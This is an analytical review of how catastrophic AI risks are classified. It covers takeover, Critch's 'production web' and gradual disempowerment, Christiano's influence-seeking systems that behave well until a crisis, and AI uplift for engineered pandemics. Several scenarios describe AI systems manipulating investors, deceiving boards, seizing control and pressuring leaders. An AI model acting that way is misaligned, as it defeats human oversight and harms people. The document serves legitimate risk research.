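Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies dangerous systems rather than catastrophes. He sorts them by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system's own self-modification, which gives eight categories. A saboteur who feeds a system unsafe training data is a deliberate cause before deployment. A cosmic ray that flips the one bit responsible for a system's friendliness is an environmental cause after deployment. Yampolskiy was most worried about AI that people make malevolent on purpose, since its designers could build in every other kind of flaw.

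Yampolskiy acknowledges that the line between before and after deployment is hard to draw for a system that keeps improving itself, and suggests asking whether such a system has passed human-level intelligence. Critch and Russell object that he also assumes the creators of an AI system share one intention. ECONOMY involves many systems with different makers and objectives, so there is no single "creator's intent" for the outcome to depart from. Yampolskiy does mention that a group of individually safe AIs may be dangerous together, but he lists this under the internal causes of a self-improving system, where it fits badly.

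Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, classify catastrophes by the AI's level and the kind of agent responsible. The levels are narrow AI; "young" AI, which is somewhat more capable than most people and must still fight for its survival; and "mature" AI, which has taken over the Earth. The responsible agents may be humans who make mistakes, want to kill or take risks for profit. They may also be AI systems with bugs or the wrong goals, or many agents interacting. Some catastrophes have no responsible agent.

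They classify risks by the AI's level of power because they expect AI to grow steadily more powerful, so the level indicates how much time remains to prepare. They also classify risks by agent, which indicates whom prevention should target. They put an AI that kills humans for world domination at the young level. They put an economy that grows without humans at the narrow level, under interactions among many agents, so in their scheme a catastrophe much like ECONOMY doesn't require AGI.

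One of their columns is for catastrophes that happen because AI does not exist or does not act, which probably means disasters that AI would have prevented. This gives MISSED RESCUE an explicit place, whereas respondents to the 2021 survey had to guess whether to count it.

### Distance from the final harm

Clarke, who also worked on that survey, posted *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, to clarify disagreements about which sources of risk matter most. He described it as a quick attempt that didn't fully satisfy him. His tree has three main branches, according to how directly AI leads to the catastrophe:

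- Misaligned AI seeks power and permanently disempowers humanity.
- AI makes another source of existential risk worse, such as an engineered pathogen, nuclear war or a lasting dystopia.
- AI makes a risk factor worse, for instance by causing conflict or by making it harder for people to find out what is true.

A smaller branch covers conflicts between powerful AI systems that could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

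TAKEOVER belongs on the first branch. ECONOMY fits the second, under a kind of dystopia that Clarke calls "value erosion", in which competition leaves humans powerless although they never explicitly lose control to AI. A war belongs on the second branch if it causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and on the third if it only leaves the world less able to deal with other dangers.

A commenter thought that dangerous technologies developed with AI, such as new pathogens, clearly belonged with the risk factors. Clarke replied that he had meant technologies that directly cause the catastrophe, such as a pathogen that kills everyone, though he admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. The commenter called this a good point, but the original suggestion was also partly right. In PANDEMIC, the pathogen is the source of the risk, and the design tool is a risk factor in Ord's sense because it makes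 such a pathogen more likely. Clarke's tree has only one place for the whole event, so where it belongs depends on whether one is classifying the pathogen or the tool.

The same commenter wanted to treat stable authoritarianism as long-term misuse of AI, arguing that a regime could hardly become so stable without AI. Applied consistently, this but-for argument would also move PANDEMIC out of the risk factors whenever the makers could not have succeeded without the tool.

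### Several codes for each risk

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) is a database of risks from earlier publications, including Critch and Russell's, built so that people could compare work that lacks a common vocabulary. It classifies each risk in several ways at once, by entity (whether a human or an AI causes it), intent (whether the outcome is intended) and timing (whether it arises before or after deployment).

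*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) scores six risks on seven dimensions. Two are intent and entity, and the other five are whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, whether one agent or many are involved, whether the causal path is linear, whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect. The paper classifies sudden loss of control as involving a single competent AI and a linear path, and gradual loss of control as unintended, non-linear and involving many agents.

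Each score points to general countermeasures. To identify more specific ones, Chin draws a path for each risk from a hazard, through an event, to the harm. For a pandemic, the hazard is a biological design tool, which a malicious actor uses to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Governments or developers could limit the tool's capabilities at the start of this path, or reduce the severity of the outbreak at the end.

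Seven scores give more information than a single label, but they still depend on judgement, as Chin acknowledges. Some are hard to accept. Chin rates the reach of sudden loss of control as "internalized", meaning the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, although Chin's example ends in human extinction. For gradual loss of control, two of the seven scores differ between the text and the summary table.

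### Two cases in three schemes

The table shows where TAKEOVER and ECONOMY belong in three of the schemes.

| Scheme | TAKEOVER | ECONOMY |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | misalignment | structural risk |
| Critch and Russell | usually Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the creators expected | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Critch and Tsimerman | intentional omnicide by AI if nearly everybody dies, otherwise outside the scheme | unintentional omnicide if nearly everybody dies, otherwise outside the scheme |

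TAKEOVER can fall under different types in Critch and Russell's scheme even if the AGI does the same thing each time. If its creators thought they were testing a minor research prototype, it is Type 2. If they expected it to transform society safely, it is Type 3. If they had publicly warned that their technology might cause human extinction and built it anyway, it is Type 4. It could also be Type 6, if an army built the AGI as a weapon and then lost control of it.

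Whether ECONOMY counts as Type 1 depends on who owns the systems. If a single company owned them all, they could do the same work with the same result, but the catastrophe would no longer be Type 1 because a unified group would be accountable.

Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide resembles ECONOMY. Machines cover farmland with solar panels because this is more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve. The machines also deliberately kill people who protest violently. Critch and Tsimerman still class the story as unintentional, presumably because these killings are not what ends humanity. Someone who gave the killings more weight could class it as intentional omnicide by AI.

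### Krueger's objection to "accident or misuse"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that the labels "accident" and "misuse" leave out the most likely kind of catastrophe. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for the harm to everybody else, unless regulation stops them. He thinks "misuse" wrongly suggests a supervillain, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But most people, in his view, are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk for a large personal benefit. He also thinks "accident" makes the result sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better.

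Readers disagreed about whether the word "accident" excuses the people responsible, and "structural" has the same problem. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, pointed out that people are blamed for accidents all the time. For example, the US government's commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, made the same point about the Boeing 737 MAX. He thought "structural" sounded more as if no specific person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point about rhetoric, but he worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. Olivier Coutu supported Krueger, noting that road-safety specialists are moving away from "accident".

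Byrnes also defended the need for some such distinction. An AGI might kill everyone even though the people who turned it on didn't want that, or because they did. He finds that newcomers tend to assume he means the intentional case, even after he repeatedly explains that he means the unintentional one. Krueger replied that "unintentional" would usually be a better term than "accident", and that people should simply spell out what they mean.

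Byrnes came to agree with Krueger about the dichotomy itself. He imagined a war in which each side's AGI helps its generals to win, as they asked, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Neither AGI has done anything its designers didn't want, and Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call either side's behaviour misuse. This part of Krueger's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the word "accident".

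Krueger claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, but he uses "structural" more broadly than Shah and colleagues do. He includes scenarios in which a race leads a team to cut corners on safety and a single AI then escapes control. Most of these would count as misalignment under the Google DeepMind definition. Critch and Russell's Type 4 covers the recklessness Krueger has in mind, but not the incentives behind it.

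### Exclusive and exhaustive categories

Sorting risks by yes-or-no questions makes the categories exhaustive, but not necessarily useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting them by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Even a useful decision tree covers only the events that meet its starting condition. Critch and Russell's tree covers only harm that AI technology precipitated, so it excludes MISSED RESCUE, and its users must decide what counts as caused by AI before they reach the first question.

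Exclusive categories need a rule for mixed cases. Yampolskiy says most of the problems he lists would fit several of his cells, and he puts each where he thinks it is most likely to occur. Turchin and Denkenberger note that accidents usually combine errors at several levels, but they think most have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. People could still disagree about how either rule applies to a particular case. Critch and Tsimerman use a more mechanical rule, assigning each case to the first category in their list that fits.

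The order of the list then matters. Suppose a would-be dictator fails to align an AGI and orders it to kill his rivals, and it goes on to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman list individuals before AI, so this would count as intentional omnicide by an individual. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, proposed the opposite rule for a similar case. If somebody tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI, Bensinger calls the result an accident, because what the person wanted no longer matters.

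The choice of whose intent takes priority can change how much risk is attributed to AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of omnicide is 10 percentage points, of which 4 involve only a human intent to kill, 3 involve only an AI's intent, and 3 involve both. If human intent takes priority, humans account for 4 + 3 = 7 points and AI for 3. If AI's intent takes priority, humans account for 4 and AI for 3 + 3 = 6. The risk attributed to AI doubles, although the estimates of what might happen stay the same.

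Other writers accept that the categories overlap. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, part of a textbook on AI safety, sort risks by whether primary responsibility lies with humans, AI systems or complex interactions. They expect most real risks to combine these, and report that many of the more than 1,600 risks in Slattery and colleagues' database don't fit neatly into one category. They treat competitive pressure separately, as an "amplifier" that makes every category worse. Overlapping categories suit a textbook, whose readers need to understand the mechanisms, but the probabilities of such categories can't simply be added to get a total.

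### What a usable scheme needs

A usable classification states the dimensions it uses, so that readers can tell which labels are alternatives. "Structural" and "narrow AI" are not alternatives, because "structural" describes how the harm arises and "narrow AI" describes the system. If people will assign probabilities to its categories, the classification also needs a rule for mixed cases before anyone makes estimates.

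The right axes and rule depend on the purpose of the classification. A developer choosing safety measures can use Shah and colleagues' areas. An investigator asking whether a company was reckless needs to know what its staff expected, which Critch and Russell's questions address. A forecaster who wants to separate the risk from AGI from the risk from narrower systems needs a scheme that has the level of AI as an axis. Of the schemes described here, only Turchin and Denkenberger's does.

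When several people use the same estimates for different purposes, it is safer to record the facts of each pathway separately and apply the rule for what counts last. The record for PANDEMIC would list narrow AI, human intent to kill, and a pathogen as the direct cause of death. A forecaster of AGI risk could then exclude it and a biosecurity agency could include it, without either having to estimate it again.

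## Does it count if many AI systems are involved and none takes over?

A record of this kind for ECONOMY would have to list the AI systems that failed, and researchers disagree about whether any would have failed. In ECONOMY, many AI systems each do what their owners asked, but the economy they run no longer supports humans. Some researchers think obedient systems could produce that result. Others think an economy could go that wrong only if the systems had already stopped working for their owners, which would make ECONOMY an ordinary alignment failure repeated across thousands of companies.

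### The production web

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote two of the taxonomies in the previous section, gives the most detailed version in his 2021 forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine being the cause. The main one runs as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and technology companies use it to build "management assistants". Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, even resolving conflicts among staff.
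2. Companies that leave decisions to people fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate their management, sometimes including the chief executive.
3. The most automated companies close deals fastest and trade more and more with each other. Together they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can keep going without any other company. This is the "production web". Within a few years software and robots replace most of its workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
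4. Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry, though what actually guides it is a large and opaque set of parameters tuned on business results. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies abandon human-run banks for being too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail that an audit would need.
5. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. It is hard to bring a legal case, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
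6. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web's facilities and cannot stop them. Production gradually uses up or ruins what humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but humans die out in every version. In one variant, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

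The stories all involve what he calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", which he compares to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, the process is competition. Any company that slows down to consult people loses business to one that doesn't. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (commenting as tkgilbert), who contributed to the concept, says that market structure and roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

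This is the backup problem from the discussion of causation, on a much larger scale. Every company in the web has competitors ready to take its place, so shutting down or aligning any one company changes little. Critch thinks we can describe the catastrophe either as the combined behaviour of many agents or as the result of competitive pressure, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The first description suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against marginalising humans, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure. He considers both worthwhile and arguably necessary.

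Some of these stories may involve a takeover. Even in the main version, the web's facilities are "well-defended" by the end. In the fastest variant, automated organisations spread across the economy within months, and early in the second year armed drones visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. A forecaster could reasonably count that as TAKEOVER, by several AI systems instead of one.

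### Slow failure and AI services

Two years earlier, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a slow catastrophe caused by pursuing goals that are easy to measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he points out that trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because we can check whether he did. It can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because there is no simple score for that. Machine learning widens this gap by making goals with a score much easier to pursue. In his scenario, police forces reduce the number of complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors own ever more profitable companies, but their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that they are influencing the world.

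People notice some of these problems and fix them by choosing better measures. Eventually the fixing becomes too complicated for humans, so it too relies on trial and error and has its own measurable goal. Everyone may never agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer for a while. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

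Christiano adds a more violent ending, in which training has also produced systems that seek influence. They behave well while that is useful to them, then stop during a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, when humans could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. The 2021 survey's *Easily measured goals* and *Influence-seeking* scenarios closely match the two halves of his post. Only the first resembles ECONOMY, because the second is a takeover by many systems. But Christiano thinks there is no clear line between a system whose measure has broken down and one that never pursued the measure.

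He presents both as consequences of failing at "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. He and Critch later disagreed on this point.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, also from 2019, gives a reason to take economies of many systems seriously. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, with some of them developing new services. Together they could do almost anything, without any single agent having long-term plans for the world. He thought this would make AI easier to keep safe than if it were one superintelligent agent, as people usually imagine. It does remove the obvious candidate for a takeover, but Critch's management and engineering assistants are services too, and his story doesn't require any of them to seek control.

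### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general mechanism. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because economies and states need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more. Pay for human labour accounts for about 60% of US output, and consumer spending for about 70%. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If a government treats its population badly enough, its soldiers may refuse orders.

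If AI systems do this work more cheaply, governments and companies lose a strong reason to look after people, even if nobody wishes them any harm. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism but cannot show how strong it is. Rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, so they are a milder case than a fully automated state. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens.

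Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI profits and share out the money would not solve the problem. Citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, which would give it leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. Companies made rich by AI would also spend money to influence policy and public opinion. Prosperity would not be a reliable sign of safety either. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

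They distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy is for. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because supplying human necessities stops being profitable. ECONOMY describes the absolute kind. Whether the relative kind is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much one values human control over the future. Carlsmith made that judgement a separate premise.

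Letting AI systems make decisions does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An automated economy that voters could still redirect, even at great expense, would therefore not qualify.

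In the early stages, humans might be on both sides of the competition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. A count of "AI-run" companies would miss much of this stage, because every company would still have people in it.

### Would every system have to be misaligned?

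In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano objected that the shareholders disappear from the production web story without explanation. If each company's AI is working for its shareholders, it may reinvest nearly everything for a time, because that will give them more later. But eventually it should spend the proceeds on what they want, including food and air. If oxygen were running short, an AI that worked for people would put as much effort into securing oxygen as it had put into building factories. So either the AIs were not really working for the shareholders, or the story leaves out some further mechanism.

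Competition might be that mechanism, if companies that spend anything on humans lose out to companies that spend nothing. Christiano thought this effect far too weak. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average, while one person saves 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the person's share is multiplied by

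10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

a fall of about 31%. She would still be nearly 7,000 times richer than when she started. Keeping humans alive and comfortable would cost a rich economy very little, so a company that did so should be able to survive.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny, but he was worried about an earlier period, when companies are racing and their owners can't agree to slow down. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards stopped cutting meetings, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

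Christiano replied that this chief executive is misaligned. A system that keeps the board content with each decision while drifting towards an outcome its members would hate is a central example of what alignment researchers try to prevent. Critch described the problem differently, saying that the web as a whole is misaligned with humanity, while each part is aligned well enough for the people dealing with it to let it continue.

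Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. One reply to critics of the 2025 paper distinguishes two meanings. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves, gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment. If it is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection, disempowerment shows, more or less by definition, that the systems were misaligned. ECONOMY uses the first, weaker standard, since each system did what its owner asked. The case is therefore coherent even if Christiano is right, though he would call it misalignment and would not expect it to happen with systems that deserve to be called aligned.

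The rest of the disagreement is about what people would do with good advice. Carl Shulman, another commenter, argued that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that the race was going to kill them. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. The AI industry was even more concentrated. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that their own survival would give them a strong motive to do it. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which the great powers have managed so far. He concluded that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk.

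Others find climate change a better comparison, since scientists have given clear warnings for decades and governments have still done too little. An adviser might also give accurate advice that is hard to act on, such as that avoiding disempowerment requires rebuilding the whole system of government. Shulman's argument seems strong against the production web's ending, because people would need little persuading to preserve the oxygen they breathe. It is weaker against the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because leaders might benefit from each step and no adviser could point to a date on which everybody dies.

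Another crux is how much effort the check-ins take. If a few people can confirm in a couple of days that an automated company is still on course, then laws requiring such checks could keep the economy safe for a long time. If checking takes a large fraction of the effort it took to train the system, hardly anyone will do it unless forced to, and the problem looks more like the alignment failure that Christiano described.

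### Other objections to gradual disempowerment

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that outcomes of this kind are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It adds that if problems emerge slowly, people may be able to deal with them as they appear.

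The last point matters most for ECONOMY, which needs every attempt at correction to fail. Kulveit and colleagues give reason to expect failure, since the people who benefit from automation gain the power to defend it. But a guess of "ten times less likely" depends partly on how outcomes are classified. If humans lose influence to a small group who own the AI systems, a critic may count the result as concentration of power, while others would call it gradual disempowerment for everybody else.

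In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection to the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh. He complains that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and sometimes reversed their spread. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects major social conflict over AI, which might start merely because people expect very powerful systems.

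This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, because the opposition might fail and the conflict could itself be dangerous. Jedlička concludes that there are more possible futures than these accounts allow for. That should make a forecaster less confident in ECONOMY, but it doesn't establish how much probability to move elsewhere.

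### Can a collective be an AGI?

Whether ECONOMY counts as a risk from AGI may depend on whether its AI systems together count as an AGI. The production web does nearly all economically valuable work, so as a whole it would have the abilities that most definitions of AGI require, even if each program in it could do only one job. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in the plural, as "highly autonomous systems".

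Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea, which they call "patchwork AGI", in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They suggest that general ability might first appear in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills, which find each other, divide up tasks and trade results. Testing each agent separately would then miss AGI's arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose putting such agents in controlled markets, with audits, reputations and rules for transactions.

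If a group of AI systems can count as an AGI, though, the same reasoning would make the human economy an intelligent being, which we don't usually call it. No employee of an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner alone, but the company can, and the economy as a whole can do everything that humans do. A group can have general *abilities* without having *objectives* of its own, and the danger in TAKEOVER comes from objectives. Critch advises against treating his processes as agents because he thinks it would confuse more than it would help.

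*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals end up harming each other or everyone else. In collusion, systems cooperate when people don't want them to. Critch's race between boards is a form of conflict. In his replies to Christiano, he also suggested something closer to collusion, in which the production-maximising parts of rival countries' industries cooperate better with each other than the countries do. Christiano asked why they would, since an American firm that gave its insights to Chinese competitors would lose money. Christiano's objection is the stronger argument, and the race is the more convincing route to ECONOMY.

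Experiments with groups of language models show that a group can have properties its members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 model-based agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random picked a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but the groups still settled on shared names. They sometimes favoured particular names even when individual agents had shown no preference. The outcome in this small example was harmless, but nobody could have found it by testing agents one at a time.

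Microsoft researchers ran something closer to ECONOMY in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. A business that paused to ask a human would have done badly. This fits Critch's second step, but it comes from a weakness of the models of the time, and more careful customer agents would make speed less of an advantage.

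Groups of agents also fail in more ordinary ways. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 1,600 records of multi-agent systems at work. The systems were built with seven frameworks, and the study identified 14 kinds of failure, such as agents ignoring each other's messages or stopping before the job is done. So connecting many agents did not by itself produce general ability, at least with the models of 2025.

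Even agents that work well together may have no lasting goals as a group. If one company's agents organised a joint action that nobody had requested, it would not follow that rival companies' systems would form a lasting group with its own goals.

### Three verdicts on ECONOMY

By the but-for test, AI as a whole is a cause of ECONOMY, because ECONOMY would not happen in a world without AI, but no single system is a cause. Competition is also a cause, since the production web would not develop without it. A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, raises the possibility that civilisation stopped organising itself around human flourishing before AI arrived. Even if it did, an economy that needs human workers has to keep them alive, and AI removes that constraint. AI therefore still counts as a cause unless something else could have removed the constraint.

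Read literally, the wording "loss of control over an AGI system" excludes ECONOMY, because no single system need be an AGI and every system still obeys its owner. To include the case, we have to treat the web as one system and ask whether humanity as a whole controls it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports a broader reading. It treats gradual disempowerment as similar to loss of control, because what matters is whether humans control the things they care about, which they might do without directly controlling the AI systems. The organisers of the 2023 essay contest, who used the "AGI system" wording, also accepted an "ecosystem of AGIs" as a topic.

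For some forecasters, this choice of reading affects the estimate more than anything else. In his replies, Critch gave at least a 10% chance to rival cultures racing to give up control of their technology until humans involuntarily died out, and at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power. If these are separate events, the literal reading leaves out more than three-quarters of their combined probability.

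A structural definition fits ECONOMY best. Grey and Segerie say that their systemic risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly, and none does at the start of ECONOMY. A web of competing companies also meets Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, because fixing one system would leave the others as they were. This holds even if Christiano is right that all the systems were misaligned, so the same catastrophe can be structural and also involve many misaligned systems.

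The exception is a web of companies that all run copies of the same model. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that similar agents can fail together, and that a human overseer may mistake their shared error for agreement. If one developer could have prevented the catastrophe by correcting the shared model, Shah and colleagues' definition would class it as misalignment or a mistake rather than as structural.

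## Is a pandemic made with narrow AI an AI risk or a biological risk?

The only AI system in PANDEMIC is a biological design tool that helps its users make the pathogen they release. A biosecurity agency would call this an engineered pandemic, while an AI company would call it misuse. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists AI and engineered biology as separate threats. Anyone estimating the probability of each has to decide where to count a pandemic that involves both.

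### Tool, adviser or attacker

AI could contribute to an engineered pandemic in three different ways. People might use a design tool, as in PANDEMIC. They might ask a general-purpose model for advice. Or an AGI might choose a pathogen as a weapon against humans.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, explained why large language models and biological design tools pose different dangers. Large language models learn from text and mostly make existing knowledge easier to find and use, so they mainly increase the number of people who could do serious harm. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. They mainly raise what Sandbrink calls the "ceiling", the worst harm that the most capable people could do, because they may eventually let skilled people make things that nobody could make before.

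Sandbrink's examples of what an AI adviser might add come from weapons programmes that failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, put a trained virologist in charge of its biological work, and he may have misunderstood something basic about the agent he was trying to produce. When Sandbrink tested ChatGPT in June 2023, it readily explained the point. He notes that the cult also failed for other reasons.

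A design tool would have been less useful to a group like that, because turning a design into a working pathogen takes skill, time and money. States have all three, but some have found biological weapons too unpredictable to be worth using. The United States developed such weapons in the 1960s but never put them in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. Sandbrink worries that better design could make biological weapons more attractive to states.

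An AGI that attacks on its own account differs from both, because it replaces the people who want to kill.

| Arrangement | Who decides to attack | What AI adds | Which definitions count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use a narrow design tool (PANDEMIC) | people | a more dangerous design | misuse of AI; engineered pandemic |
| People take advice from a general-purpose model | people | knowledge and help with problems | misuse of AI; engineered pandemic; AGI risk if the model counts as AGI |
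| An AGI uses a pathogen | the AGI | the decision, the plan and perhaps the work | loss of control; AGI risk |

Definitions of AI risk that include misuse cover all of these. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main pathways from AI to human extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, with biological and chemical weapons as the leading example. The second is AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests, and it typically assumes AGI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* likewise separates existential risks due to human decisions from takeover by an autonomous system. It covers only transformative AI, which can include tools, so PANDEMIC would qualify only if the design tool were transformative.

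An AI that advises people planning a pandemic is hard to classify for anyone who wants to estimate risk from AGI alone. Someone who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI arrived in September 2026 would count a pandemic planned with the newest models as misuse of AGI, but someone with a more demanding definition would not count the same pandemic that way.

Sandbrink also expected the two kinds of tool to converge. A language model might operate a design tool for a user who could not operate it alone, or might itself become the best design tool. "Narrow" would then describe at most one component of what the pandemic's makers used. A reasonable rule is to classify the pandemic by the systems its makers needed. It would still count as made with narrow AI if an expert used a chatbot only to save typing, but not if a novice needed the chatbot to run the design tool.

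### Uplift and the but-for test

Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. When measuring it, the people without AI should still have search engines and textbooks. Otherwise, information anyone could look up will be counted as uplift. Sandbrink describes an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with language models and came away with ideas for obtaining dangerous pathogens. No second group tried the same thing with a search engine, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the models added.

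Suppose an attempt to make a pathogen succeeds with probability *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it, and call the ratio *u* = *p*₁/*p*₀. If AI never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, the share of successful AI-assisted attempts that needed AI is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ = 1 − 1/*u*.

If an AI system doubles the success rate of attempts to make a pathogen, half the successes would not have happened without it. If it raises the rate by only a tenth, that share is about 9%. When investigators know only that the makers of a pathogen used AI, the share is a reasonable first guess at the probability that they needed it.

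The ratio covers only what happens once somebody tries. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, and AI might change both. Sandbrink points out that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat look more achievable, more groups may attempt it. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, there would be four times as many successes, and three-quarters of them would be due to AI. Even a model that gave no real help could cause a pandemic if it gave enough people the false confidence to try and one of them got lucky.

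### What 153 novices managed

The best public evidence on uplift is about language models used as advisers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the usual safety classifiers switched off.

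The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and was very unlikely to be with only nine successes in total.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not enable most beginners to do a virologist's work, but weak evidence that the chatbots added nothing.

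In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By the formula above, about 30% of successes with AI would have depended on it at the central estimate, and about 62% at the top of the interval. At the bottom, access would have reduced success. These shares apply to a single laboratory task, not to pandemics.

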